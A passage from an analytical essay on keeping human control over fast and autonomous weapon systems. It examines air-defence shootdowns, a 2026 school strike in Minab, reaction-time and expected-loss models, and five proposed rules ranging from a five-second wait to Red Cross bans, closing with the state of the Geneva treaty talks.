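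But campaigners may accept these systems because the systems mostly shoot at missiles, not because campaigners have lowered their standard for weapons that attack people. The Air Force's decision to take authority away from the crews after the Patriot shootdowns also suggests that standards have not fallen. Bode and Watts acknowledge that militaries have made some tactical changes, but argue that no military has seriously reconsidered the trend towards automation.

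The study has limits that affect this claim. Its public sources had gaps. Bode and Watts did not observe crews at work, and a system that can fire automatically may rarely do so. They also left out active protection systems, where the argument from reaction time is strongest.

They also chose their detailed cases because something had gone badly wrong. Besides Vincennes, Flight 752 and the Patriot shootdowns, they examined the destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014. Such cases show how supervision can fail, but not how often. To estimate that, researchers would also need to count the times an operator correctly overruled the machine or held fire, as the captain of Sides did, but those decisions seldom lead to an inquiry.

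### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit a primary school next to an Iranian military site in the southern town of Minab. Iranian officials put the death toll at about 175, including more than 150 schoolgirls, according to *US lawmaker presses CENTCOM chief on deadly Iran school strike* (Turan, 2026). The National's *US Democrats demand answers to Iran primary school bombing* (2026) gave an earlier Iranian figure of at least 168, which it described as unverified.

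The United States has confirmed that it used AI in the war, but not that AI selected the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). More than 120 House Democrats then asked whether the Maven targeting software had identified the school and whether a person had checked the target. In May, Cooper told a House committee that the school was near an active cruise missile base. He declined to accept responsibility while the investigation continued.

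The investigation's findings have not been published, so reports of them remain allegations. According to Common Dreams, the New York Times reported in March that investigators had provisionally blamed US forces. The building had once been part of the neighbouring base, which suggests that the target information may have been out of date. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

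A stronger allegation about AI appeared in September. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter article, relays a Bloomberg investigation into the unreleased review. The article lists old intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes, but its headline presents AI as the only cause.

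The strike was part of the background to a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their concern is plausible, but it doesn't show what happened in Minab. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn were still proposing questions for lawmakers to ask the Defense Department about AI targeting and its protections for civilians (2026, *Questions for Congress*).

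Human reaction time almost certainly had nothing to do with the strike. A school is a fixed building, and nobody has to attack one within half a second of seeing it. Preliminary US assessments reported in the press suggest that the weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that can take an hour or more to reach a distant target.

Time pressure could still have come from the number of targets. If 20 analysts each work 12 hours to check 1,000 targets, they have about 14 minutes per target. Spending an hour on each would require 84 analysts or a slower campaign. Commanders can choose either of these, but neither would give a person more time to respond to a grenade already in the air.

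Extra time would also have helped only if the analysts had used it to make the right check. If the school was on a target list because it had once belonged to the base, they needed a recent picture of the site, because studying the old record for longer would not have revealed the error. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). That could help if the software compares targets with newer information rather than repeating what is in an outdated file.

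## Is reaction time the right test for human control?

The crews who shot down the Tornado, Iran Air Flight 655 and Flight 752 killed a total of 468 people by mistake. All three crews would count as in control of their weapons under a reaction-time test, because each had far longer than half a second to act.

People also draw opposite conclusions from the same half-second limit. Cummings cites it to explain why militaries let defensive weapons authorise a launch. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group that wants to ban fully autonomous weapons, has complained that an operator may get only half a second to override a robot. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, quotes the complaint and concludes that militaries should stop relying on real-time human control. All three accept that a person can be too slow, but measuring reaction time cannot settle their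 disagreement over what militaries should do.

### Reacting without judging

A person who has to decide quickly uses a different kind of reasoning, according to Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*. He wrote the paper for diplomats as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who want limits on such weapons. Automatic reasoning is fast and suits practised tasks such as riding a bicycle. Deliberative reasoning is slower and needs attention and memory, so stress or a deadline easily disrupts it. Someone with half a second has only the automatic kind, which has four weaknesses:

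- It settles on one answer and suppresses doubt.
- It invents causes and intentions. An observer who sees people loading rakes onto a truck may conclude that they are loading rifles.
- It accepts suggestions, including a computer's choice of target.
- It ignores missing evidence. A man firing a rifle may look hostile to someone who has not noticed the wolf attacking his goats.

Sharkey uses this distinction to rank five ways of controlling a weapon. Ideally, a person deliberates about the target before starting any attack. Choosing from a computer's list of targets could also be acceptable if the person has time to consider the options properly. He rejects the other three, in which a person approves a single target picked by the computer, has a limited time to veto the attack, or plays no part at all.

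Sharkey therefore rejects some weapons that have a human in the loop. He cites an experiment by Cummings in which people supervised Tomahawk missiles in flight. Those who only had to approve the computer's recommendations were significantly less accurate when the computer was wrong. To show the harm done by a short veto period, he cites the two Patriot shootdowns in 2003. These fit less well, because the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and, on Hawley's account, a mistaken order caused the launch against the F/A-18.

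But more time doesn't guarantee better judgement. Heller describes a 1993 experiment in which trained naval officers assessed approaching aircraft in six 18-minute scenarios. They had radar emissions, airline schedules, intercepted conversations and replies to radio warnings. They still favoured evidence that supported their conclusions and neglected how common each type of aircraft was. The order in which the evidence arrived also strongly affected their assessments, and experience made almost no difference. In a 1995 experiment, Patriot operators made more errors when misleading information appeared early in an aircraft's track.

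Quick judgements can also be good. Cummings notes that experts usually make difficult decisions quickly, because comparing every option would take too long. The naval officers' experience may have helped them so little because intuition needs frequent feedback. A pilot gets it from every landing, but an air-defence officer may never see a real attack.

The half-second threshold is still useful as a lower limit, because a person who can't press a button in time can't make a judgement in time either. But a person with more than half a second isn't necessarily in control. If judging a target takes about seven seconds, as regaining awareness of the road does for distracted drivers, then an officer with five seconds can stop a weapon but may not know whether to.

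### Uncertainty can matter more than speed

Cummings suggests deciding what to automate by how much uncertainty a task involves. She extends Rasmussen's division of human behaviour into skills, rules and knowledge by adding expertise. Uncertainty increases down the table:

| Kind of reasoning | What a person does | Example | How easily a machine can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Makes practised corrections | Holding an aircraft at the right altitude | Most easily, with good sensors |
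| Rule | Follows a known procedure | Using the manual after a fire warning | Often, if the rules cover the situation |
| Knowledge | Works out a plan when no rule fits | Landing an airliner on the Hudson River | With difficulty |
| Expertise | Uses experience and intuition to judge quickly | Deciding whether to release a weapon | With the most difficulty |

The Hudson landing took place in 2009, after birds disabled both engines of an airliner leaving New York. The captain had to decide whether he could reach an airport or should land on the river. He chose the river, and all 155 people on board survived. He had only a few minutes, but Cummings argues that no autopilot could have worked out what to do.

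Speed is the best reason for automation at the top of the table, where machines are reliable as well as fast. It is a weaker reason further down, because a machine that quickly chooses the wrong target is no better than a slow person. The same drone can face different levels of uncertainty. Cummings thought in 2017 that a drone could probably hit a fixed target on a military base by itself, but could not find a particular person and be sure of killing nobody else.

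Image recognition has improved much since then, so her view of what machines can do may be out of date, but the distinction is still in use. In the essay *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. He opposes them in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He argues that more data and computing power will not solve this problem, because AI calculates probabilities and does not understand what it sees. That explains why machines make some mistakes that people would not, but it doesn't prove that machines will always make more mistakes than people.

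A limit in seconds has a practical advantage over Cummings's scale because an engineer can calculate how long a missile will take to arrive, while her scale has no units. A machine can also be wrong without registering any uncertainty, as when Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile.

A longer time budget can also reduce uncertainty, because an operator who can wait ten seconds may see an aircraft turn away. If the time budget is too short for anyone to respond, it doesn't matter that a person would have judged better.

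### When nobody can respond in time

Suppose a weapon detects an object too late for any person to respond. The machine can either fire or do nothing. Let p be the probability that the object is hostile, F the loss from a wrongful shot and M the loss from a missed threat. If interception is certain to succeed, the calculation is the same as for automatic brakes. Firing is better when its expected loss, (1 − p)F, is less than the expected loss from holding fire, pM, which means when

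p > F / (F + M)

If a wrongful shot and a missed threat are equally bad, firing is justified only if the object is more likely than not to be hostile. If a wrongful shot is nine times as bad, p must be above 0.9. The threshold is higher when interception might fail. If the losses are equal and the interceptor stops only half of real threats, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67, assuming that a wrongful shot does as much harm as before.

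Human reaction time does not appear in the formula. It shows that there is no time to ask a person, but the machine should still fire only if p is high enough.

The value of p depends on both the weapon's accuracy and where an army uses it. Suppose a machine correctly flags 99 per cent of hostile objects and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. If 100 of every 1,000 approaching objects are hostile, it flags 99 hostile objects and 9 harmless ones, so p is 0.92 for a flagged object. If only one in 1,000 is hostile, it flags about one hostile object and ten harmless ones, so p is about 0.09. Firing at every flagged object would then be wrong even with equal losses.

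People often ignore such base rates too. Heller repeats a hypothetical case from RAND in which a commander learns that three enemy officials are in a white Jeep with a black roof. A drone destroys a matching Jeep, but it is carrying civilians. Most local cars fit the description, and the commander has not checked how many do.

The 2003 Patriot figures give a rough estimate of p in a real war. Friendly fire made up 18 per cent of engagements, so p averaged about 0.82. Assuming every interception would have succeeded, firing was better on average unless a wrongful shot was more than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile through. But the average is a poor guide to a single engagement, such as the one with the Tornado.

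Somebody also has to choose F and M, which means deciding how to weigh the lives of a ship's crew against those of an airliner's passengers. People have time to do this long before an attack.

### Who sets the deadline?

Militaries create some of the time pressure they cite as a reason for automation. Schwarz argues in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* that when a military prioritizes speed, people inevitably have less time to decide. She adds that software which predicts events and recommends actions creates a sense of urgency, so operators feel they should act on its suggestions instead of thinking them over.

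One of her examples is ATLAS, a US Army programme to help the crews of ground vehicles find, identify and engage targets three times as fast as they can manually. The software offers a list of objects, and a person chooses from it. Suppose a crew has 30 seconds before an enemy can fire, and takes 24 of them to find and identify the target, leaving six for judgement. Software that did the same work in eight seconds would leave 22. The commander could let the crew use the extra 16 seconds to check the target, or tell them to fire sooner and look for another one. Faster software can therefore increase human control if the crew is allowed to spend the saved time on judgement.

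Extra time helps only if operators are willing to question the machine. Schwarz draws on the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who argues that people tend to attribute intentions to machines whose workings they cannot see. They may treat a sophisticated machine as the expert and themselves as novices. A crew that does this could have 22 seconds and still accept the first suggestion. Schwarz adds that frequent software updates can make it harder for operators to learn how a system behaves and when it is likely to fail.

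Many earlier choices can also give people more time to respond without requiring anyone to react faster. A navy can use a radar aircraft to detect missiles earlier, two governments can keep their swarms further apart, and a commander can attack fewer targets per day.

The objection to this criticism is that opponents set some deadlines. A soldier who fires a grenade from 100 metres gives a tank crew a third of a second to react. Gaining time can also be expensive or dangerous. A tank that stays far enough away to avoid grenades may be unable to protect its infantry. But the objection doesn't apply to deadlines that an army sets itself. If a campaign plan allows analysts 14 minutes per target, the planners can allow more by adding staff or slowing the pace.

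### Exercising control earlier

A person can control a machine without acting at the last moment. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its account of control on "guidance control", a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza that explains when people are responsible for what they do. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) summarises the theory as saying that a responsible person can think an action through beforehand, change it for ethical reasons, and decide without coercion or manipulation.

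Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to machines with two necessary conditions:

- Tracking: the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: it must always be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or use.

That person also needs to understand the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that someone who can't understand what it can really do may lack meaningful control even while operating it. Being in the loop is not enough either. They use Horowitz and Scharre's example of a person whose whole job is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

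By these conditions, a weapon that nobody can stop in time may be under better human control than one operated by a crew. Trophy reacts too fast for anyone to veto a shot, but it responds to the most important fact, that a projectile is heading for the vehicle. The result also traces back to an officer if that officer knew the danger to nearby soldiers and chose to switch Trophy on. Trophy meets the tracking condition less well if it can't detect those soldiers.

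The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado failed on tracking because identification failures kept the system from responding to its commanders' strong reason to spare British aircraft. Tracing was also weak, because the people who knew that Patriot misclassified aircraft were not the ones deciding whether to fire.

Schwarz gives an example of why understanding matters. Researchers trained a neural network to distinguish wolves from dogs, and it learned to rely on snow in the background. An operator who didn't know this and saw only the word "wolf" would have no reason to suspect that the animal was a dog in the snow.

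Miller (2025), a philosopher who writes about military ethics, raises a difficulty for tracking by arguing that a machine can't respond to moral reasons as such. It can only follow rules based on physical signs that stand in for those reasons, such as a rule to shoot at armed people in a certain colour of uniform if nobody else is close by. This matters little when the sign is reliable, as with a grenade flying at a tank, but much more when a child might be carrying a toy gun.

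Another objection is that circumstances can change after a person has decided. Scholars disagree about whether control at the planning stage is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Roorda, who thinks that following NATO's targeting procedures can preserve meaningful control, and Asaro, who insists that a person must decide to start each attack shortly before it happens.

Devitt compares the problem to archery. An expert who waits for the wind to drop controls the shot, even though nobody can steer the arrow in flight. But the longer an arrow or missile takes to arrive, the more can go wrong. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each hour that a civilian enters a target building. An attack one hour after the decision carries a 1 per cent risk, but an attack 24 hours after the decision carries a risk of 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21 per cent. Early decisions therefore work best for places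 that change slowly or weapons that act soon after activation.

A machine could reduce this risk by responding to the change itself. Devitt imagines a missile that detects a child entering the building and aborts. By the tracking condition, this missile would be under better human control than an ordinary one, even though no person intervened after launch. Asaro's standard instead requires a person to decide on the attack near the time it takes place.

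Tracing can also lead to unfair blame. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, writes that the purpose of such control is to avoid "responsibility gaps", in which no moral agent is responsible for what a system does. A government could appear to close the gap by naming an officer who had no real influence over the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that this would be unfair and hard to enforce in court, because criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and an opportunity to act. Miller would instead share moral responsibility among everyone who knew the risks, including designers, manufacturers, commanders and operators.

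Miller also treats control as a matter of degree. The amount needed depends on factors such as how predictable the weapon is, how far it can travel, how much force it carries and whether civilians are nearby. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) similarly want the required control to vary with the mission, the place and the way the weapon performs its task.

Reaction time still matters in these accounts. Miller would ban weapons with the human out of the loop but accept some with a human on the loop, under strict conditions. The time available helps determine which kind a weapon is, but it cannot settle whether the weapon meets the other conditions.

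### How good is human judgement in combat?

Heller, an international lawyer, thinks critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly. Real soldiers are often exhausted, frightened or angry. In one study he cites, 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants. In another, anxious police officers shot about one in five surrendering suspects. Reviews for the US and Canadian militaries were pessimistic about training people out of such biases.

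Besides showing automation bias and lapses of vigilance, people who supervise machines can distrust a system that is right. Heller repeats the view that distrust of Aegis contributed to the Vincennes disaster. Supervisors are also likely to err when they suddenly have to go from doing little to making a difficult decision.

Heller would move human decisions to an earlier stage. People who program or activate a weapon usually have more time and less stress than people in a battle, so they can deliberate. They could also certify the weapon and its targets before use, as Cummings proposes. Heller adds that an autonomous weapon applies rules that people gave it, so it does not decide whom to kill in the way a soldier does. He therefore agrees with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven that control can come before the attack, but he rejects the term "meaningful human control", which he takes to mean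 control during the attack.

His evidence against human judgement is strong, but it is much less informative about machines. He argues that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do. This argument compares people's measured errors with the expected performance of future weapons. An army cannot use a sleep-deprived cadet's mistakes to estimate how often a particular machine would mistake a civilian for a soldier.

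Some of Heller's own examples also show that people carry mistakes from planning into combat. In 2021 the US military expected a suicide attack in Kabul from a car of a certain make and model. Drone operators saw a matching car, overlooked signs that it was civilian and killed ten people, seven of them children. In 2015 US forces attacked a hospital in Afghanistan that they had assumed was a Taliban base. They took its arches as confirmation because a nearby Taliban base had similar ones, although arches are common in the region. A weapon programmed with either assumption could have made the same mistake.

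Schwarz uses much of the same psychology and also doubts that people can properly control AI weapons, but she objects to letting machines decide to kill. She thinks that killing should remain morally difficult, and that soldiers who leave it to machines may lose the ability to judge it. Her disagreement with Heller is partly about values. Tests could in principle show whether people or machines cause fewer wrongful deaths, but a machine's lower error rate would not be enough if a person ought to face each decision to kill.

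Ramos defends human judgement even though his own failed. In 2009, twenty hours into a battle in Afghanistan, radio intercepts and reports from snipers and machine gunners all indicated that the enemy was approaching. He authorised his men to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. He thinks that software that flagged contradictions in the information might have prevented the mistake, but he still wants a person to decide. His case supports giving soldiers better information more strongly than it supports the claim that they judge better than machines.

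### When a slow veto costs lives

Waiting for a person to decide can be deadly. Heller quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, a critic of autonomous weapons, who predicted in 2007 that people would often have too little time to make decisions on which survival depends. Devitt sees a machine's ability to know something sooner than a person as a reason to consider using it. The attack on the Stark suggests how harmful delay can be, though the ship's gun may not have had a clear shot.

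The expected-loss calculation can show when a human check is worth the delay. Suppose a machine proposes targets and a person reviews each one. The person stops a share r of the wrongful shots, but a share d of the real threats get through because the review takes too long or the person wrongly refuses to fire. If interception would otherwise succeed, the review reduces the expected loss when

r(1 − p)F > dpM

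Suppose 90 per cent of a machine's proposed targets are hostile, and a review lets through 10 per cent of real threats. If a wrongful shot is as bad as a missed threat, the review is worthwhile only if it stops more than 90 per cent of wrongful shots. If a wrongful shot is nine times as bad, stopping more than 10 per cent is enough.

The hurried, trusting operator in the drift-diffusion example stopped only 40 per cent of the machine's mistakes. With the same 10 per cent of threats getting through, that operator would do net harm in the first case and net good in the second. Even a poor check can save lives if wrongful shots do enough harm, though Bode and Watts call supervision "meaningless" when the supervisor cannot realistically exercise control. With the same weapon and equally fast operators, a crew could be right to keep its veto near a busy airport and give it up on the open ocean.

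## What rules have been proposed to keep people in control of fast systems?

Five proposed rules would each let a tank's defences fire at an incoming grenade before anyone could react, but would restrict a drone that searches a road for enemy vehicles among civilian cars. The rules differ mainly in when a person has to decide. The decision can come seconds before each shot, at the moment a commander sends the weapon out, or years earlier, when an army tests it or governments agree which weapons to allow.

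### A five-second wait

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule would normally cover attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft. It would exempt active protection systems and the guns that intercept rockets and mortar rounds. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress.

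ARI bases the lower limit on studies of drivers resuming control of automated cars, which it cites as evidence that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness and gain little after about seven. The study by Lu and colleagues, on which ARI relies, only partly supports this. Its participants watched clips of traffic without taking control of anything, and they were still improving at some tasks well after seven seconds. An officer deciding on an attack also has to work out who is inside a vehicle, in addition to its position and speed.

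The value of five seconds depends on how good the evidence is. In the drift-diffusion model, suppose that a person watches for a fixed time T and then picks whichever answer the evidence favours. The total evidence at that point averages vT, with a standard deviation of s√T, so

accuracy = Φ(v√T / s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. With v and s at 1, five seconds gives an accuracy of 99 per cent. If evidence builds up a quarter as fast, five seconds gives only 71 per cent, and the person would need about 43 seconds to reach 95 per cent.

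ARI takes its upper limit from research on combat identification, in which delays of about ten seconds in position updates made identification significantly less effective. Those delays left soldiers with outdated information, which may mislead them about where friendly troops are, whereas an officer who spends ten seconds watching a live picture learns more. The finding is still a useful warning that the officer needs live pictures during the wait, not just the snapshot that the machine analysed, because a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h covers about 83 metres in five seconds.

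The group also cites the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado and says the operator had less than ten seconds. The British inquiry put the time at about one minute, which would mean the crew fired despite having twelve times the proposed minimum.

The proposal's main weakness is that making operators wait does not ensure that they think. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts this, calling time "a necessary but insufficient condition". It says operators also need training, displays that show the basis for a recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it.

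Congress would have to close two gaps in the rule. First, if the weapon fired whenever five seconds passed without an objection, an operator who was looking elsewhere would be treated as having consented, so the rule would have to treat silence as a refusal. Second, several recommendations could share the same five seconds. If the software proposed a target every second, each target would wait five seconds, but the operator would have an average of only one second to consider it. To guarantee the operator five seconds for each target, the law would have to limit the software to 12 recommendations a minute per operator.

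Another problem is that commanders could waive the rule. ARI concedes that the delay would be a disadvantage against an opponent whose weapons had no such delay. Commanders would therefore be most tempted to waive the rule in a war against a capable enemy, when software might be proposing the most targets.

### Certification before use

Cummings would focus human control on approving the target and the weapon before an attack. In her Technology and Society essay, she calls this "meaningful human certification" and explains it with two military disasters.

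In 1999 a US Air Force satellite-guided bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. Faulty maps contributed to the wrong coordinates, and the reviewers did not notice the error. In 1994 American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on a control aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the colleague talking to the fighters from the same aircraft did not know.

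Cummings concludes that the most useful human decision about a fixed target comes days or weeks before the attack, when senior officers choose the target. A Tomahawk missile can then hit a mapped building from over 1,000 miles away more accurately than a pilot could. People make serious mistakes about moving, unidentified targets, but in 2019 she thought machine vision was still worse.

Cummings proposes a rule with two parts. A senior person must certify that the target is lawful and set the conditions for attacking it. Testing must also show that the weapon identifies targets significantly better than people do in similar circumstances, responds better to unexpected events, and follows the rules of engagement. She thinks the military would be obligated to use such a weapon if one ever passed. She would also end American manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

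The embassy bombing shows the limits of testing the weapon alone, because an accurate weapon will hit the wrong building if someone gives it the wrong coordinates. Cummings acknowledges a more basic weakness, which is that engineers do not yet know how to test weapons that rely on machine learning. They cannot predict when an image-recognition program will mistake one object for another.

Even for a system that behaves consistently, proving that errors are rare takes a lot of testing. If a weapon wrongly attacks a fraction p of the harmless objects it meets, the chance of n tests without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below p, testers must reduce this chance to 5 per cent, which takes about 3/p tests without a mistake. To show beforehand that Patriot would do better than its 2003 rate of one error in 20,500 friendly flights, testers would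 have needed about 61,000 such flights without an error, 1.5 times as many as the coalition flew in the war.

Tests also have to resemble the conditions in which the weapon will be used. The Pentagon's Maven software, which picks out objects in images, was first trained on data from the war in Afghanistan. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, it was of little use for monitoring refugees when Russia invaded Ukraine, and the developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine. The group wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each system would come with a list of the conditions in which engineers had tested it, its known failures, and the uses for which it was not certified. Commanders could see from the list which conditions nobody had tested, though it would not prove that a weapon was safe.

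### Pre-authorisation within limits

*Meaningful human command*, the 2023 chapter on authorising weapons in advance, proposes that commanders record a weapon's limits in an "advance control directive". This is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients set out which treatments to give or withhold if they become unable to decide.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) proposes combining limits on the weapon with control of its surroundings, such as keeping civilians out of the area, and supervision by someone who can intervene.

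A simple calculation shows why limits on area and time help. Suppose that a drone searches an area of A square kilometres for T hours, that r civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre every hour, and that the drone mistakes a fraction q of them for military targets. Then

expected mistakes = r × A × T × q

A drone that encounters two vehicles per square kilometre per hour and misjudges 1 per cent of them will make two mistakes on average if it searches 25 square kilometres for four hours. Restricting it to 5 square kilometres for one hour cuts the average to 0.1 with the same software. A limit on the number of attacks would also cap the harm if the error rate turned out to be much higher than expected.

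The evidence for pre-authorisation comes mostly from existing practice. Aegis crews already use it at sea, but that does not show it would be equally safe over a town.

Two differences also weaken the medical comparison. Patients decide about their own bodies, whereas a commander's directive puts other people at risk. Doctors can also work out what a patient would have wanted in a situation the directive does not cover, but a weapon may be unable to do this for its commander.

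The main weakness of pre-authorisation is that human control depends on how narrow the limits are. An order that lets a drone attack any military vehicle in a province for a month specifies a target, an area and a duration, but leaves almost every decision to the machine. Even narrow limits can become outdated if civilians move into the area.

### Control that varies with the weapon and mission

Amoroso and Tamburrini think that one standard of human control cannot suit every weapon. They say that answering the main ethical and legal objections to autonomous weapons requires a person to catch the machine's mistakes, be accountable for the attack, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about human life.

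One proposal is a set of if-then rules that would set the amount of human control according to what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. The default would be the strictest of Sharkey's five levels of control, in which a person deliberates about the target. Governments would have to agree internationally on any exception.

The case for this scheme rests mainly on law and ethics, with support from research on automation bias, and includes no experiments showing that a particular level of control prevents a particular share of mistakes. Still, the scheme's central idea fits the history of air defence well, because automatic fire that makes sense against missiles over open sea is much more dangerous where airliners are flying.

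The main weakness is that somebody has to define the categories and apply them. Governments would argue over each exception, and an army could describe an attack as defensive to qualify for less human control. A mission can also change category while the weapon is in the air. A drone might start over an empty training ground and follow a vehicle into a village, where the rules would require human control even though the operator may have lost contact with it.

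### The Red Cross's bans and limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. The treaty would ban those whose effects people cannot adequately predict. In a working paper for the final round of expert talks, the ICRC (2026) also recommends banning those designed or used to target people directly.

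In a position first published in 2021, the Red Cross proposed that all other autonomous weapons be allowed to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. A civilian lorry carrying ammunition is usually a lawful target too, but because of how it is used, which is harder for a machine to recognise. The Red Cross also called for limits on the duration, area and scale of these weapons' use. It suggested using them only where no civilians are present, and wanted people to be able to supervise them and switch them off in time.

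The Red Cross relies on the laws of war and on ethical objections to letting machines kill people, not on measurements of operators. Its distinction between people and objects has a practical basis. A soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded stops being a lawful target, and a machine may not detect the change. A tank usually remains a lawful target, but the distinction is incomplete because its crew can also surrender.

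A permanent ban could also forbid a weapon that would harm fewer civilians than human soldiers would. Heller, who expects machines eventually to follow the laws of war better than people do, would consider that a serious drawback. The more immediate weakness is that the countries with the most advanced militaries are among the least willing to accept binding rules.

### The five rules applied to two cases

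Suppose there are two weapons. One protects an armoured vehicle from a grenade that will arrive in a third of a second. The other is a drone that looks for enemy vehicles on a road that civilians also use.

| Proposal | Vehicle defence | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Five-second wait | Exempt | A person has at least five seconds to decide, unless a commander waives the rule |
| Certification | May fire alone if tests show that it recognises grenades | May attack alone if it identifies targets significantly better than people do |
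| Pre-authorisation | May fire alone once an officer switches it on within set limits | May attack alone within the limits that a commander has set |
| Control that varies | May fire alone if governments agree on an exception | A person deliberates about each target |
| Bans and limits | May fire alone, but perhaps not in a crowded street | May not attack alone near civilians |

All five proposals can accommodate the vehicle defence. A grenade in flight is easy to recognise and carries no people. Engineers can also test the defence relatively easily by firing grenades at an empty vehicle. Cummings wrote her certification rule for offensive weapons, but the same kind of test works here.

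The proposed rules differ on how to protect bystanders, whom some vehicle defences can kill. The five-second rule exempts all vehicle defences, wherever the vehicle is. A pre-authorisation rule could require the crew to switch the system off when infantry or civilians are close, and the Red Cross's limits would also support such a requirement. The exemption is sensible for individual shots, but it doesn't account for the decision to switch the system on, which people have time to make.

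The disagreement over the drone is deeper because better test results could not resolve it. If tests showed the drone mistaking one civilian vehicle in 10,000 for a target, while trained people mistook one in 1,000, Cummings would want the military to use it. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still want a person to deliberate, because a lower error rate would not put a moral agent in charge of the decision to kill. The Red Cross would still object to letting the drone operate alone among civilians.

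The proposals also differ on what happens when jamming cuts a drone's radio link. Under the five-second rule, the drone would have to give up the attack unless a commander had already waived the rule. A certified drone could carry on, and so could a pre-authorised one until its authorised time ran out. Under the two remaining proposals, the drone would have to stop.

An army could apply several of the rules to the same drone, since they operate at different stages. It could test the drone on local vehicles, confine it to one stretch of road for an hour, and still have a person approve each attack. A drone that circles for an hour loses little by waiting five seconds, or even a minute, for approval.

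### Where the treaty talks stand

No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons, but the ordinary laws of war apply to them. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

Governments have discussed further rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed by consensus on the elements of a possible instrument. The text is not binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

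The experts described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The description contains no time limit. According to an unofficial, machine-generated United Nations transcript, the chair explained that a system's capabilities matter, not the purpose it was designed for. On that reading, a weapon with an automatic mode could count even if its crew approved every shot.

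Another problem with this wording, according to the international lawyer Aurel Sari in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), is that it could cover sensors and software that only sometimes supply a weapon with data. Governments might then have to review their legality as if they were parts of a weapon.

The experts affirmed that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Human Rights Watch also blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. It says negotiators removed several references, including those to predictability and reliability, which are central to the Red Cross's proposed ban, and to design and development, the stage at which certification would have to start. Reuters reports that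 the United States wanted flexibility on human judgment.

An earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and proposed restricting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". Negotiators changed the text before adopting it, so the draft is evidence of what they discussed but not of what they agreed. The experts' 2023 report had already called for limits on targets, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

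Governments may interpret the agreed text differently. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey stated hours before the text was adopted that its references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Turkey also understood the text to allow autonomous functions, including for self-protection, within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". Such pre-authorisation would leave little room for a mandatory wait before each attack. Turkey's statement does not bind anyone else, but it shows how a government could accept the text while giving its crews no real-time role.

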